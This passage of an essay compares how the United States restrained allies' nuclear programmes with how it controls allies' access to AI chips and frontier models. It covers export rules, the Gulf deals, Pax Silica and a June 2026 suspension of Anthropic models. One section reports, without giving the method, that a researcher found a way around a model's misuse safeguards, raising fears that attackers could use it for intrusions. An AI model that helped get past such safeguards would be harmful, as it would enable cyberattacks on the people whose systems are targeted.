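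The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 made this exchange nearly universal. The five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 can keep them. The other members promise not to acquire any and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a large gap because it permits enrichment and reprocessing under safeguards and lets a member withdraw on three months' notice. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that splits easily, producing reactor fuel or, if it continues far enough, material for a bomb. Reprocessing extracts plutonium, which can also serve either purpose, from used fuel. During the negotiations, American officials warned that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" and then leave, according to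 documents in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008).

Under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, a country must have a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States before it can buy American reactors or fuel. Since 1978, new "123 agreements" with countries that have no nuclear weapons have had to give the United States a veto over enriching or reprocessing the material they cover. They also let the United States demand its exports back if the country tests a nuclear explosive.

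In a 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. It now gets about a quarter of its electricity from four reactors of South Korean design. The agreement lets it ask for new terms if Washington gives another Middle Eastern country a better deal, so a concession to Saudi Arabia could reopen the Emirati bargain. Taiwan later accepted a similar ban, but most countries have refused to give up a right that the NPT allows them.

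### Protected states that still wanted the bomb

Many protected states considered building nuclear weapons, which suggests that guarantees did not remove the need for them. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, cites the political scientist Gene Gerzhoy's count that 12 of 27 American client states explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, notes that more than half of the thirty or so states that have considered nuclear weapons since 1945 were aligned with the United States. By the 1970s, five of the fourteen NATO allies of the United States had considered them, compared with one of the Soviet Union's seven Warsaw Pact allies. This difference between the blocs is weak evidence, because if allies in both had been equally likely to consider nuclear weapons, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur by chance about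 three times in ten.

In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, Bleek and Lorber (2013) concluded that security guarantees significantly reduce the recipients' tendency to seek nuclear weapons. They drew on a statistical analysis of many countries and a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s.

The raw counts do not contradict them, because patrons tend to protect countries in danger, which have the most reason to want a bomb. The invented figures below show how a guarantee could reduce interest in nuclear weapons in every kind of state and still seem to increase it overall.

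| States that explore nuclear weapons | With a guarantee | Without a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Endangered states | 4 of 8 (50%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| Safe states | 0 of 2 (0%) | 1 of 8 (12.5%) |
| All states | 4 of 10 (40%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |

A statistical study can correct for this only as far as it can measure danger. Lanoszka cites other studies that found a weaker link between alliances and proliferation. In one, states with and without a nuclear protector were about equally likely to have a weapons programme. In another, alliances were only weakly related to several measures of proliferation.

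His own explanation is that a guarantee can lose its value even if the treaty doesn't change, because allies judge it mainly by the conventional troops the patron keeps nearby. They begin to explore nuclear options when they expect a large withdrawal. In mid-1977, when President Jimmy Carter was planning to take American ground forces out of South Korea, a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested to the American ambassador that South Korea should get the same nuclear umbrella as Japan. The ambassador thought this made no sense, since South Korea already had an alliance treaty and American nuclear weapons on its soil, but the scientist evidently no longer trusted these to protect his country.

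### Combining a threat with a promise

A patron can also threaten to abandon a client that builds nuclear weapons. Gerzhoy argues in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* that a patron may have to make this threat, because no guarantee is certain enough to satisfy a client in danger. He adds that the patron must promise not to abandon the client if it complies.

Suppose a client state would value fully reliable protection at 10 but thinks its patron is 70 per cent likely to keep its word, so the guarantee is worth 7. Suppose also that a bomb would add 3, after the cost of building it.

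| Situation | Client gives up the bomb | Client builds the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| The patron makes no threat | 7 | 7 + 3 = 10 |
| The patron will leave if the client builds it | 7 | 3 |
| The same threat, but the client thinks the patron only 20% likely to keep its word | 2 | 3 |

If the patron does not threaten to abandon it, the client accepts the guarantee and still builds the bomb. A believable threat makes the client give up the bomb, but only while it thinks the patron is more than 30 per cent likely to defend it. Lanoszka questions how a threat of abandonment can end an interest in nuclear weapons that fear of abandonment caused. It can if the client still has protection to lose, but his objection holds when the patron already seems to be leaving.

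Lanoszka concludes that "deterring nuclear weapons interest is easier than eliminating it" and that economic and technological pressure works better than military threats once a programme has begun. Gerzhoy thinks the client's military dependence decides the outcome.

### West Germany

West Germany joined NATO in 1955 after its chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, promised not to produce nuclear weapons on its territory. West Germany could still acquire them elsewhere or help another country make them. According to Lanoszka, its fear of abandonment grew when American newspapers reported plans for large troop withdrawals from Europe, and it soon joined France and Italy in a project to develop nuclear weapons together. Charles de Gaulle ended the project after he came to power in France in 1958.

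Eisenhower did not object to German nuclear weapons, but John F. Kennedy did. In September 1962 he told Britain's defence minister that if Germany began a programme, the United States "might even have to 'haul out'" of Europe, according to records in the Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question*. He did not say this to the Germans, but early in 1963, after Adenauer had signed a treaty of cooperation with de Gaulle, Washington made its displeasure clear in Bonn too. That February the West German defence minister assured Kennedy that there would be no nuclear "adventures", alone or with the French.

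In return, the United States kept hundreds of thousands of troops in West Germany and, under a NATO plan, gave West German forces physical access to American nuclear weapons there. It also proposed a Multilateral Force, a fleet with nuclear missiles and crews from several NATO countries. Kennedy warned the British that if this proposal failed, the Germans might eventually try a secret arrangement with France or build weapons themselves. President Lyndon Johnson later dropped the proposal, and Miller notes that West Germany then began to show interest in nuclear weapons again.

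West Germany had no secret bomb programme for American intelligence to detect. In May 1963 Kennedy's national security adviser ordered the CIA and the Atomic Energy Commission to look for nuclear cooperation between France and West Germany, and the State Department later reported no evidence of any. In an estimate that June, intelligence analysts found no West German plans for an independent nuclear force, but they expected large civilian facilities to bring the country to the threshold of one. A year earlier, the American embassy had reported that some German leaders kept the possibility "at back of their minds". After 1958, this history looks more like an effort to keep the option open than the "pursuit of the bomb" that Gerzhoy calls it.

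West Germany gave up the option of building nuclear weapons when it signed the NPT in 1969. *German Nuclear Independence from Washington?* (Payne 2026) describes a long domestic quarrel before the signing. The finance minister, Franz Josef Strauss, feared that the treaty would leave Germany "boxed in", while the foreign minister, Willy Brandt, supported it. Brandt became chancellor after the September 1969 election and signed. Lanoszka therefore attributes the signature more to domestic politics than to American pressure. Both explanations can be partly right, since American pressure may have kept Bonn from starting a programme in the early 1960s even if the election determined when it signed the treaty.

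### South Korea

In 1970 President Richard Nixon decided to withdraw about 20,000 of the roughly 60,000 American troops in South Korea, after barely consulting its government. President Park Chung-hee responded by starting a secret nuclear weapons programme. The programme depended on foreign suppliers, and its most important planned purchase was a French reprocessing plant that could extract plutonium.

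India's nuclear test in May 1974 made American officials look more closely at other countries. They found that South Korea's attempted purchases abroad were consistent with a weapons programme, and by early 1975 they thought the country could have a limited nuclear force within ten years.

Washington put pressure on the suppliers as well as on South Korea. It asked France to cancel the plant, while Canada agreed to sell South Korea a power reactor only if it joined the NPT, which it did in April 1975. American diplomats then warned Park's government that it was endangering loans and licences for its nuclear power stations, as well as its partnership with the United States. In return for compliance, they offered help with civilian nuclear technology. South Korea gave up the French plant in January 1976. A few months later the American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, warned that Washington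 would review the whole relationship if South Korea still pursued nuclear weapons.

Park had good reasons to yield. South Korea faced a hostile North Korea, needed American loans and reactor fuel, and had no other patron. His scientists had also built little that he would have to give up, so Lanoszka calls the country an "easy target". The Americans threatened to withdraw support for the alliance and the reactors at about the same time, so it is hard to tell whether military or economic dependence mattered more.

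South Korea remained interested in nuclear weapons despite the pressure. Carter's 1977 plan to withdraw US troops, which he later suspended, revived the fear that had started the programme. In 2004 South Korea admitted to the IAEA that its scientists had secretly separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1982 and enriched a little uranium in 2000.

### Taiwan

Taiwan began planning a nuclear weapons programme after China's first nuclear test in 1964. In 1969 it bought a research reactor from Canada of the same type that India used to make plutonium for its 1974 test. Taiwan also built a small reprocessing laboratory.

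IAEA inspections and American intelligence raised suspicions that Taiwan was seeking nuclear weapons. In 1976 the United States pressed Taiwan's premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, into promising not to reprocess spent fuel, and the next year it made Taiwan temporarily shut its research reactor and dismantle its reprocessing laboratory. It mainly threatened to end nuclear cooperation, when Taiwan was about to open its first nuclear power station and needed American fuel. Washington was also seeking better relations with Beijing, and Lanoszka thinks this strengthened its resolve, since a Taiwanese bomb would have wrecked those relations.

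The United States gradually reduced its protection of Taiwan, ending diplomatic relations in 1979 and the defence treaty a year later, though it continued to sell arms. Taiwan resumed nuclear weapons research in the 1980s, and inspectors did not stop it. The decisive evidence of this research came from Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, who was spying for the CIA and fled to the United States in January 1988.

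Chiang, by then president, died the same month. Washington demanded that his successor's government close the reactor permanently, and Taiwan agreed within weeks. Taiwan depended on American weapons, and nuclear power stations that ran on imported fuel had recently supplied close to half its electricity. The mutual defense treaty had lapsed eight years earlier, so Taiwan yielded to keep what remained of American support.

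### Britain, France, Israel and Pakistan

Britain decided to build a bomb in 1947, two years before NATO existed, and tested one in 1952. American secrecy slowed the programme but did not stop it, because British scientists had learned a great deal during the war. In 1958 the United States resumed cooperation. Britain has since relied on American technology, including the missiles that carry its warheads, so its arsenal has not made it independent of the United States.

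France tested its first bomb in 1960 and, unlike Britain, can maintain its weapons without American technical support. Kennedy opposed helping the French because he feared that the Germans would then want a bomb too. But France could manage without American help, so withholding that help gave him little control over French decisions. France also risked less by angering the United States, because Soviet forces would have had to cross West Germany, and get past the American army there, to reach France.

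Israel had no defence treaty with the United States and built its reactor at Dimona with French help. American inspectors visited the site in the 1960s, but the programme continued. In 1969 President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir apparently reached an understanding that Israel would neither test nor declare nuclear weapons, and the United States stopped pressing Israel to join the NPT.

US policy toward Pakistan is the clearest case of a patron putting another goal ahead of stopping an ally's nuclear programme. Pakistan began its programme after losing a war to India in 1971. The United States cut off most aid in April 1979 over Pakistan's enrichment work, but restored it on a much larger scale after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, because it needed Pakistan to supply the Afghan resistance. The Pressler Amendment of 1985 required the president to certify each year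 that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device. Presidents did so until 1990, the year after the Soviet army left Afghanistan. By then Pakistan could build a bomb, and it tested several in 1998.

### When civilian help spreads weapons

When a patron offers reactors in return for restraint, it also gives the client some of what a weapons program needs. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) found that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue and acquire nuclear weapons. This was true even of help that sounds harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. Fuhrmann concluded that no nuclear assistance is proliferation-proof.

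Iran received American civilian nuclear help between 1957 and 1979, when its ruler was friendly to the United States. A guest post for the Council on Foreign Relations describes how Iran secretly carried out reprocessing experiments between 1988 and 1992, using fuel pellets irradiated in its Tehran research reactor. The United States had supplied that reactor under the previous government. A client's promise may legally bind later governments, but the scientists and equipment remain even when those governments no longer want the alliance.

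Governments already interested in a bomb might seek civilian nuclear help as cover, in which case the help would not have caused their interest. Taiwan's purchase of a reactor fits that description. But the reactor still made a bomb easier to pursue, so suppliers should worry whether or not their help creates the interest.

Suppliers also have motives besides restraint. Fuhrmann studied a data set of more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and concluded that states use nuclear help to strengthen their allies, to win over the enemies of their enemies and, if they are democracies, to support other democracies. A supplier with these aims may hesitate to punish a client for cheating. Civilian help can make a client better able to build a bomb, but it can also give the patron more power to stop it, because a client that depends on foreign reactors and fuel is easier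 to punish, as South Korea and Taiwan learned.

### South Korea's new demands

South Korea is now trying to recover some of the autonomy it gave up. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea* explains that under the current 123 agreement, South Korea needs American consent to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel that the agreement covers. Japan already enriches uranium and has had advance American consent to reprocess since 1988, although its large reprocessing plant has yet to open. South Korean governments resent the difference, though the country's past secret experiments give Washington some reason to treat the two countries differently.

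Talk of a South Korean bomb has also returned. In 2023 President Yoon Suk-yeol said publicly that the country could build nuclear weapons, which brought an old conservative demand to the presidential level, according to CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation*. The United States and South Korea responded that April with the Washington Declaration, which calmed the debate but did not end it. The United States promised closer consultation on nuclear planning, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT.

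In a November 2025 joint fact sheet, the United States approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered submarines and promised to work on "avenues to source fuel". It also supported a process that could lead to civilian enrichment and reprocessing. A submarine reactor is not a weapon, but inspectors cannot check its fuel in the usual way while the submarine is at sea.

South Korea and the United States opened formal negotiations on nuclear submarines in Seoul on 2 June 2026 (Park 2026, *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*). Later that month, Eliot Kang, a former American non-proliferation official, warned that talk of nuclear arms could complicate the negotiations (Lee 2026, *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*). The second round, planned for July, had still not taken place when South Korea approved its acquisition strategy in November. Korea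 JoongAng Daily's *Korea fast-tracks nuclear submarine project* reports an official estimate of 28.9 trillion won ($21.3 billion) for the total cost and a target of putting the first submarine into service in the late 2030s.

South Korea hopes to avoid reopening its civilian agreement. It wants a separate deal under section 91 of the Atomic Energy Act, which covers military cooperation, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval* (2026). Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, and Shin Beom-chul, a former South Korean vice defence minister, expects the non-proliferation advocates among them to seek more conditions.

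China has objected as well. At an IAEA meeting on 18 November, its ambassador said that the agency's board and all its members should decide how to monitor the submarine fuel. The United States replied that the agency already had authority to negotiate with South Korea, according to Cho's *US Backs IAEA Authority To Negotiate South Korean Submarine Safeguards*. South Korea told the agency that it intends to make the fuel at home from imported uranium enriched to no more than 20 per cent.

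That plan would give South Korea more control than Australia will have under AUKUS, since Australia is to receive sealed reactors with the fuel already inside. But South Korea would still need a foreign supplier of enriched uranium. The Korea Times' *Time to turn ROK-US agreement into action* (2026), an opinion article, urges the government to settle who will supply the fuel, who will own it and what will happen to it once spent. If the United States is the supplier, it could delay the submarines by withholding fuel even after the reactors are built.

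### When control worked

Patrons were best able to stop a client from building nuclear weapons when the client needed something from them that it could not get elsewhere. South Korea and Taiwan needed American arms and reactor fuel, and they could not turn to the nearest rival powers, which were their enemies. France could defend itself and build its own reactors. Pakistan could also turn to China, which reportedly helped design its bomb. These differences support Lanoszka's emphasis on economic and technological dependence, but they do not refute Gerzhoy, because the clients that most needed American fuel also needed American arms.

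Acting early also helped. A government that has not yet built a reprocessing plant loses little by cancelling the order, and its patron can ask the seller to refuse. Once a country has its own nuclear material and trained designers, an embargo mainly punishes it for what it already has. But early action may have mattered less than these cases suggest, because the countries the United States caught early also had the weakest industries and might have yielded later too.

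Miller asks why clients started nuclear programmes if they could expect such pressure. In West Germany's case, he argues, Washington had no credible reputation for enforcing restraint until the 1970s. But Lanoszka doubts that other governments learned much from the treatment of South Korea and Taiwan, because the United States pressed them quietly to avoid alarming Japan and China. Pakistan could also see that Washington's priorities changed. A patron's threat is therefore most believable when the client can offer nothing the patron values more than its nuclear restraint.

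Patrons had to keep checking on an ally even after a threat had worked. Nuclear programmes are relatively easy to watch because reactors are large, few companies sell the equipment, and inspectors can count fuel rods. Even so, Taiwan resumed its research within about ten years of promising to stop, and the United States needed a spy in the research institute's leadership to prove it.

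## What the United States and China have offered and withheld in AI

A country that bought an American reactor kept needing fuel for it, so the United States still had something to withhold after the sale. A government whose companies lead in AI has similar means of pressure, one of which works much faster than a fuel embargo.

### Chips, data centres and hosted models

Companies train and run frontier AI on specialised chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan with machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. The United States claims legal authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so it can require an export licence for almost any advanced AI chip. A buyer that is refused a licence can keep using its existing chips for years, but it gradually falls behind countries that can get newer ones.

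A data centre houses thousands of these chips and supplies them with power and cooling. The control it gives a patron depends on where it is and who runs it. If an American cloud company runs a data centre in Abu Dhabi, the US government can order the company to turn customers away. The host government could seize the building, but it would lose the company's engineers, software updates and replacement chips.

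Most people who use a frontier model don't have a copy of it. They send requests to the supplier's servers, where the model runs, and receive only its answers. The supplier keeps the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone would need to run it. The supplier can therefore cut off a customer, or a whole country, almost at once, and leave them with no model to run.

In the 1990s the United States tried to stop strong encryption from spreading abroad and failed, because people could copy the software freely. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) explains that hosted models are easier to control because the supplier decides who gets access, and even a thief with a copy would usually need a data centre to run it. However, some developers, including leading Chinese ones such as DeepSeek, publish their models' weights.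 Anyone with enough chips can run a downloaded copy, and the developer cannot take it back.

### The chip rule of January 2025

A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule that sorted the world into three groups.

| Group | Members | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Almost unlimited |
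| Second | Most other countries, including Poland, Israel, India and the United Arab Emirates | About 50,000 chips per country up to 2027, with more for approved companies |
| Third | China, Russia and about twenty other countries under American arms embargoes | None |

A government in the second group could double its allowance by aligning its export controls and technology security with Washington's. This was an open offer of AI chips in exchange for some autonomy. The cap would have limited what these countries could build, since one American company, xAI, already had about 100,000 such chips in a single data centre. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most capable closed models.

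The groups did not match American alliances. Nineteen of NATO's 32 members were in the second group, including Poland, which could not get chips on the same terms as Germany even though the United States had promised to defend it. The Philippines, which has had a defence treaty with the United States since 1951, was also in the second group. Ireland, which is neutral, was in the first.

The rule never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, President Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. The department said the rule burdened American companies and treated dozens of friendly countries as second-rate. On the same day, it warned companies that using AI chips made by Huawei, the Chinese technology company, anywhere in the world could break American export law. The Trump administration dropped the limits on how much its partners could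 buy from American companies but kept discouraging them from buying Chinese alternatives.

### The Gulf deals

Trump was touring the Gulf that week. In Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments announced a campus of data centres that would use 5 gigawatts, according to the Emirati newspaper The National. That is nearly as much as the Emirates' four nuclear reactors produce. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that the Emirates could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, an Emirati AI company, and the rest to American companies building there. Under the Biden rule, the whole country would have had a basic allowance of about 50,000 chips over three years.

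In return, the Emirates promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, to keep American technology from reaching third parties, and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as its own. American companies would run the data centres in Abu Dhabi. The chips arrived more slowly than the announcement suggested. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for G42 and the same number for Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, on strict security and reporting conditions. By approving chips in batches, the United States keeps leverage that it would lose if they all shipped at once.

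The condition on Chinese technology predates these deals. G42 had bought equipment from Huawei and owned shares in Chinese companies. Under American pressure, it sold the shares and began removing the equipment, and its chief executive said that the company could not work with both the United States and China. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under security assurances that the American and Emirati governments had helped to arrange.

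So far, this kind of pressure has affected hardware more than software. In September 2026 Humain unveiled a platform built on a Chinese company's open model, even though Saudi Arabia has a deal with Nvidia, according to the Indian newspaper Business Standard. A buyer that runs an open model on its own machines doesn't have to send data to the developer, so the US government may consider such models less dangerous than Huawei's equipment, though this one still gives Saudi Arabia an alternative to American models.

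Neither government's published terms forbid the Emirates from training its own models, which it already does. The deal gives it more computing power for this, but its freedom to use that power still depends partly on American licences for the next shipment of chips.

### The American AI Exports Program

In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, to preserve American leadership in AI and reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. The order creates a programme in which groups of companies offer "full-stack" packages of chips, cloud services, systems for preparing data, AI models, security measures, and applications for fields such as health care or farming. The companies must name their target countries and say who will build, own and operate the data centres.

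The programme opened for proposals on 1 April 2026, with a deadline of 30 June. The US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026) lists the benefits for companies whose packages are selected. American officials will promote the packages to foreign governments, may give priority to the companies' export licensing questions, and will help the companies find federal financing, which can include loans and insurance.

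Buyers do not have to make commitments about their own AI development or foreign policy. The order directs the State Department to encourage partner countries to adopt "pro-innovation" regulation, but the programme would influence them mainly by making them dependent on their suppliers. A health service, for example, cannot easily change supplier once it has built its records, software and staff training around one system.

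American officials describe the product in two ways that partly conflict. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, called it a "sovereign AI stack" and said in the same announcement that it would make America the "indispensable engine" of its allies' AI. A country can own the building and the chips and still depend on an American supplier for the model. The word "sovereign" is much more accurate if the model runs on local servers under local control.

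### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, Latin for "silicon peace", to secure the supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven countries signed its declaration at the start: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The Emirates signed on 14 January 2026, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Signs Pax Silica Declaration*, and India followed in February. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, counts 25 signatories by August 2026.

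Pax Silica is clearly directed at China, even if the American documents on it don't name China. In October 2025 China announced broad export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. It planned to decide case by case whether to allow exports for making advanced chips or for AI with possible military uses. In November it suspended those rules for a year as part of a trade truce, but it had shown that it could interrupt the supply.

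Much of Pax Silica therefore resembles the pooling of strength in traditional theories of alliances. South Korea makes memory chips, Japan makes chipmaking materials, and other members have minerals or cheap energy. The United States needs some of these as much as its partners need American models. But a partner may be unable to use its advantage. The Elcano Royal Institute's paper *Pax Silica* argues that Europe's lack of a common semiconductor policy weakens its bargaining position, even though it is home to ASML.

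The founding declaration is not legally binding. In the text the Lithuanian government published, the signatories say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. A signatory could withhold its best model and still claim to have tried to provide access.

In late June 2026 Washington published another declaration, in which nearly three dozen countries committed to pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). It is probably the AI Opportunity Statement, for which ITIF counts 35 signatories. By signing, governments agree to give up some freedom in regulating AI, but not in developing it.

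The European Union signed the founding declaration the same week. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents signing as contributing to Europe's own "tech sovereignty". Soon afterwards, a Commission spokesman discussing planned technology talks with Washington said that European legislation was not up for negotiation.

Washington may have made a more intrusive request of the Philippines. After the Philippines joined Pax Silica in April, the two governments planned a 4,000-acre industrial hub north of Manila. In May the head of the Philippine agency responsible for the site said that Washington had asked for the zone to operate under American law, with diplomatic immunity for American staff, and that Manila had refused. Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, denied seeking immunity and said he wanted legal certainty for investors.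 Either way, the Philippines kept its jurisdiction and stayed in the initiative. Tens of thousands of opponents still protested in November (Maxwell, 2026, *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*).

### What the San Francisco Declaration binds

On 15 November 2026 ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Tulsa Today printed the full text, which consists mainly of two shared definitions.

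The signatories define sensitive technologies as goods, software, materials and knowledge that are essential to AI supply chains and would give a hostile actor a meaningful military or economic advantage if stolen or transferred. Critical infrastructure includes the ports, communications networks, energy supplies and digital platforms those supply chains depend on. The signatories call protecting both "a shared endeavor" and resolve to set up working groups. The State Department proposed five groups, on subjects such as supply chains and the use of AI in key industries.

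The declaration creates no enforceable obligations. It has no deadlines, penalties, dispute procedure or exit clause, no promise to defend anyone, and no limit on any member's AI development. The members did not agree on a name for the technology. The text uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, with a footnote defining it as artificial intelligence for some participants.

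The definitions could still matter later, because a government that has agreed that certain software is sensitive will find it harder to refuse when Washington asks it to restrict exports of that software to China. But each country would have to make a new decision to impose the restriction.

The money is also uncertain. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica fund. In December, Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish how much of it Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. It also found no confirmed recipient of the up to $50 million the department had offered for a planned system to verify cargo in Panama.

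China's official science newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, accused the ten countries of forming an "exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain. Its *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) predicts that excluding China will raise costs and that the members' own companies will lose customers. The prediction about costs is reasonable, but the declaration imposes no obligations, so it is hardly a blockade.

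### The cutoff of June 2026

In the spring of 2026 the American company Anthropic gave a limited number of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, so that they could repair their own systems before attackers had similar tools. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mythos found weaknesses in classified American systems within hours during a government test. Only a few foreign countries, including Britain, could evaluate the model at first. Anthropic then announced that it would extend the scheme, called Project Glasswing, to 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries.

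In early June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, was for a much smaller group.

On Friday 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both versions for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

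Anthropic shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to screen users by nationality (Hoefer, 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*). Its older models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the case the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

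### The government's reasons

The government did not publish its letter, so its reasons are known mostly from officials' remarks and press reports. A researcher at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with the White House. Officials feared that attackers could use the method to break into computer systems. They also worried about use by Chinese and Russian military intelligence, according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).

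Another report suggested that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Hoefer cautions that the claim came from a single source, and Anthropic said officials had never raised it.

Anthropic replied that the method was narrow, that it had revealed only minor and previously known flaws, and that other public models could find the same ones. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with clear and fair procedures. If officials held every company to the standard they had applied to Anthropic, it said, they would essentially stop all new frontier releases. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this argument. But it had also spent months warning about what Mythos could do, so officials had some reason to take a reported weakness in its safeguards seriously.

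### The British request and the restoration

Britain asked for an exemption, and the prime minister's office was lobbying the White House by 15 June (Ingham, 2026, *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump*). Two days later, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reported the American answer as "zero chance". The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release. Britain had been in a similar position in 1946, when it lost access to American nuclear secrets.

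An earlier technology agreement with the United States had not given Britain any claim to the model either. The two countries signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding memorandum on AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing, in September 2025. Washington suspended work on it that December, reportedly because of disagreements over trade.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies (first reported in Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). The permission covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, so a French engineer at an approved American bank could use the model even though the French government could not. On the same day Anthropic's rival OpenAI said it was limiting the release of its new GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

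The US government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Ubergizmo's *US Lifts Export Restrictions On Anthropic Mythos And Fable Models* (2026) reports that it revoked the licensing requirement. Fable became available again, and the plan to give Mythos to organisations in more than 15 countries resumed. The Commerce Department can still withdraw access when it sees fit, according to an Axios article that Ya Libnan republished.

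The European Union signed the Pax Silica declaration on 23 June, during the cutoff. The declaration's promise to try to give trusted partners access had no visible effect on when access was restored.

### Critics of the order

*Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) reports several criticisms of the order. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called it "baffling" because the administration had been loosening its controls on selling advanced chips to China, yet had now barred close allies from an American model that some were already using to find weaknesses in critical systems. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought the order gave the government too much control over computing. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a nation dependent on others for its technology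 could be "unplugged overnight".

Hendrix compares the order with a memorandum Trump had signed a week earlier, which told American security agencies to make sure that no company could disable an AI system their missions depended on. When its own forces were the customer, the administration thus understood very well the danger of a supplier being able to switch off their AI.

The legal objection is that export controls fit hosted models poorly. The controls regulate the movement of goods, software and technical information across borders, but a hosted model's weights stay in the United States. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says it is unclear whether existing law supports treating access to a model as an export. He also notes that the Commerce Department does not enforce its existing control on model weights.

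The evidence that the episode was an attempt to coerce allies is weak. Washington does not appear to have demanded any concession from Britain or anyone else in return for access. It was trying to keep a dangerous tool from its enemies, and its allies were affected because they were foreign. The order was also disruptive at home, since it cut off Anthropic's American customers too. A future order may be less disruptive. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to work out which of their users are foreign nationals, and a supplier that can sort users by nationality can cut off one country without affecting the others.

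Allied governments responded cautiously. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, wanted trusted partners to help set the controls instead of having them imposed. The European Commission kept asking for access to Mythos, though it already had access to a cybersecurity model from OpenAI. It had also just proposed a law to keep Europe's access to important AI from depending on foreign governments. NATO's treaty gives members no right to each other's AI models, and Stanciuc expected the alliance's leaders to leave the subject almost entirely out of their official business when they met in Ankara in early July.

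### American tests before British ones

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the American government had tested them. Mint, citing Politico, reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems first and had followed this policy for every new frontier model.

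Anthropic did not give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations. AISI's director told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

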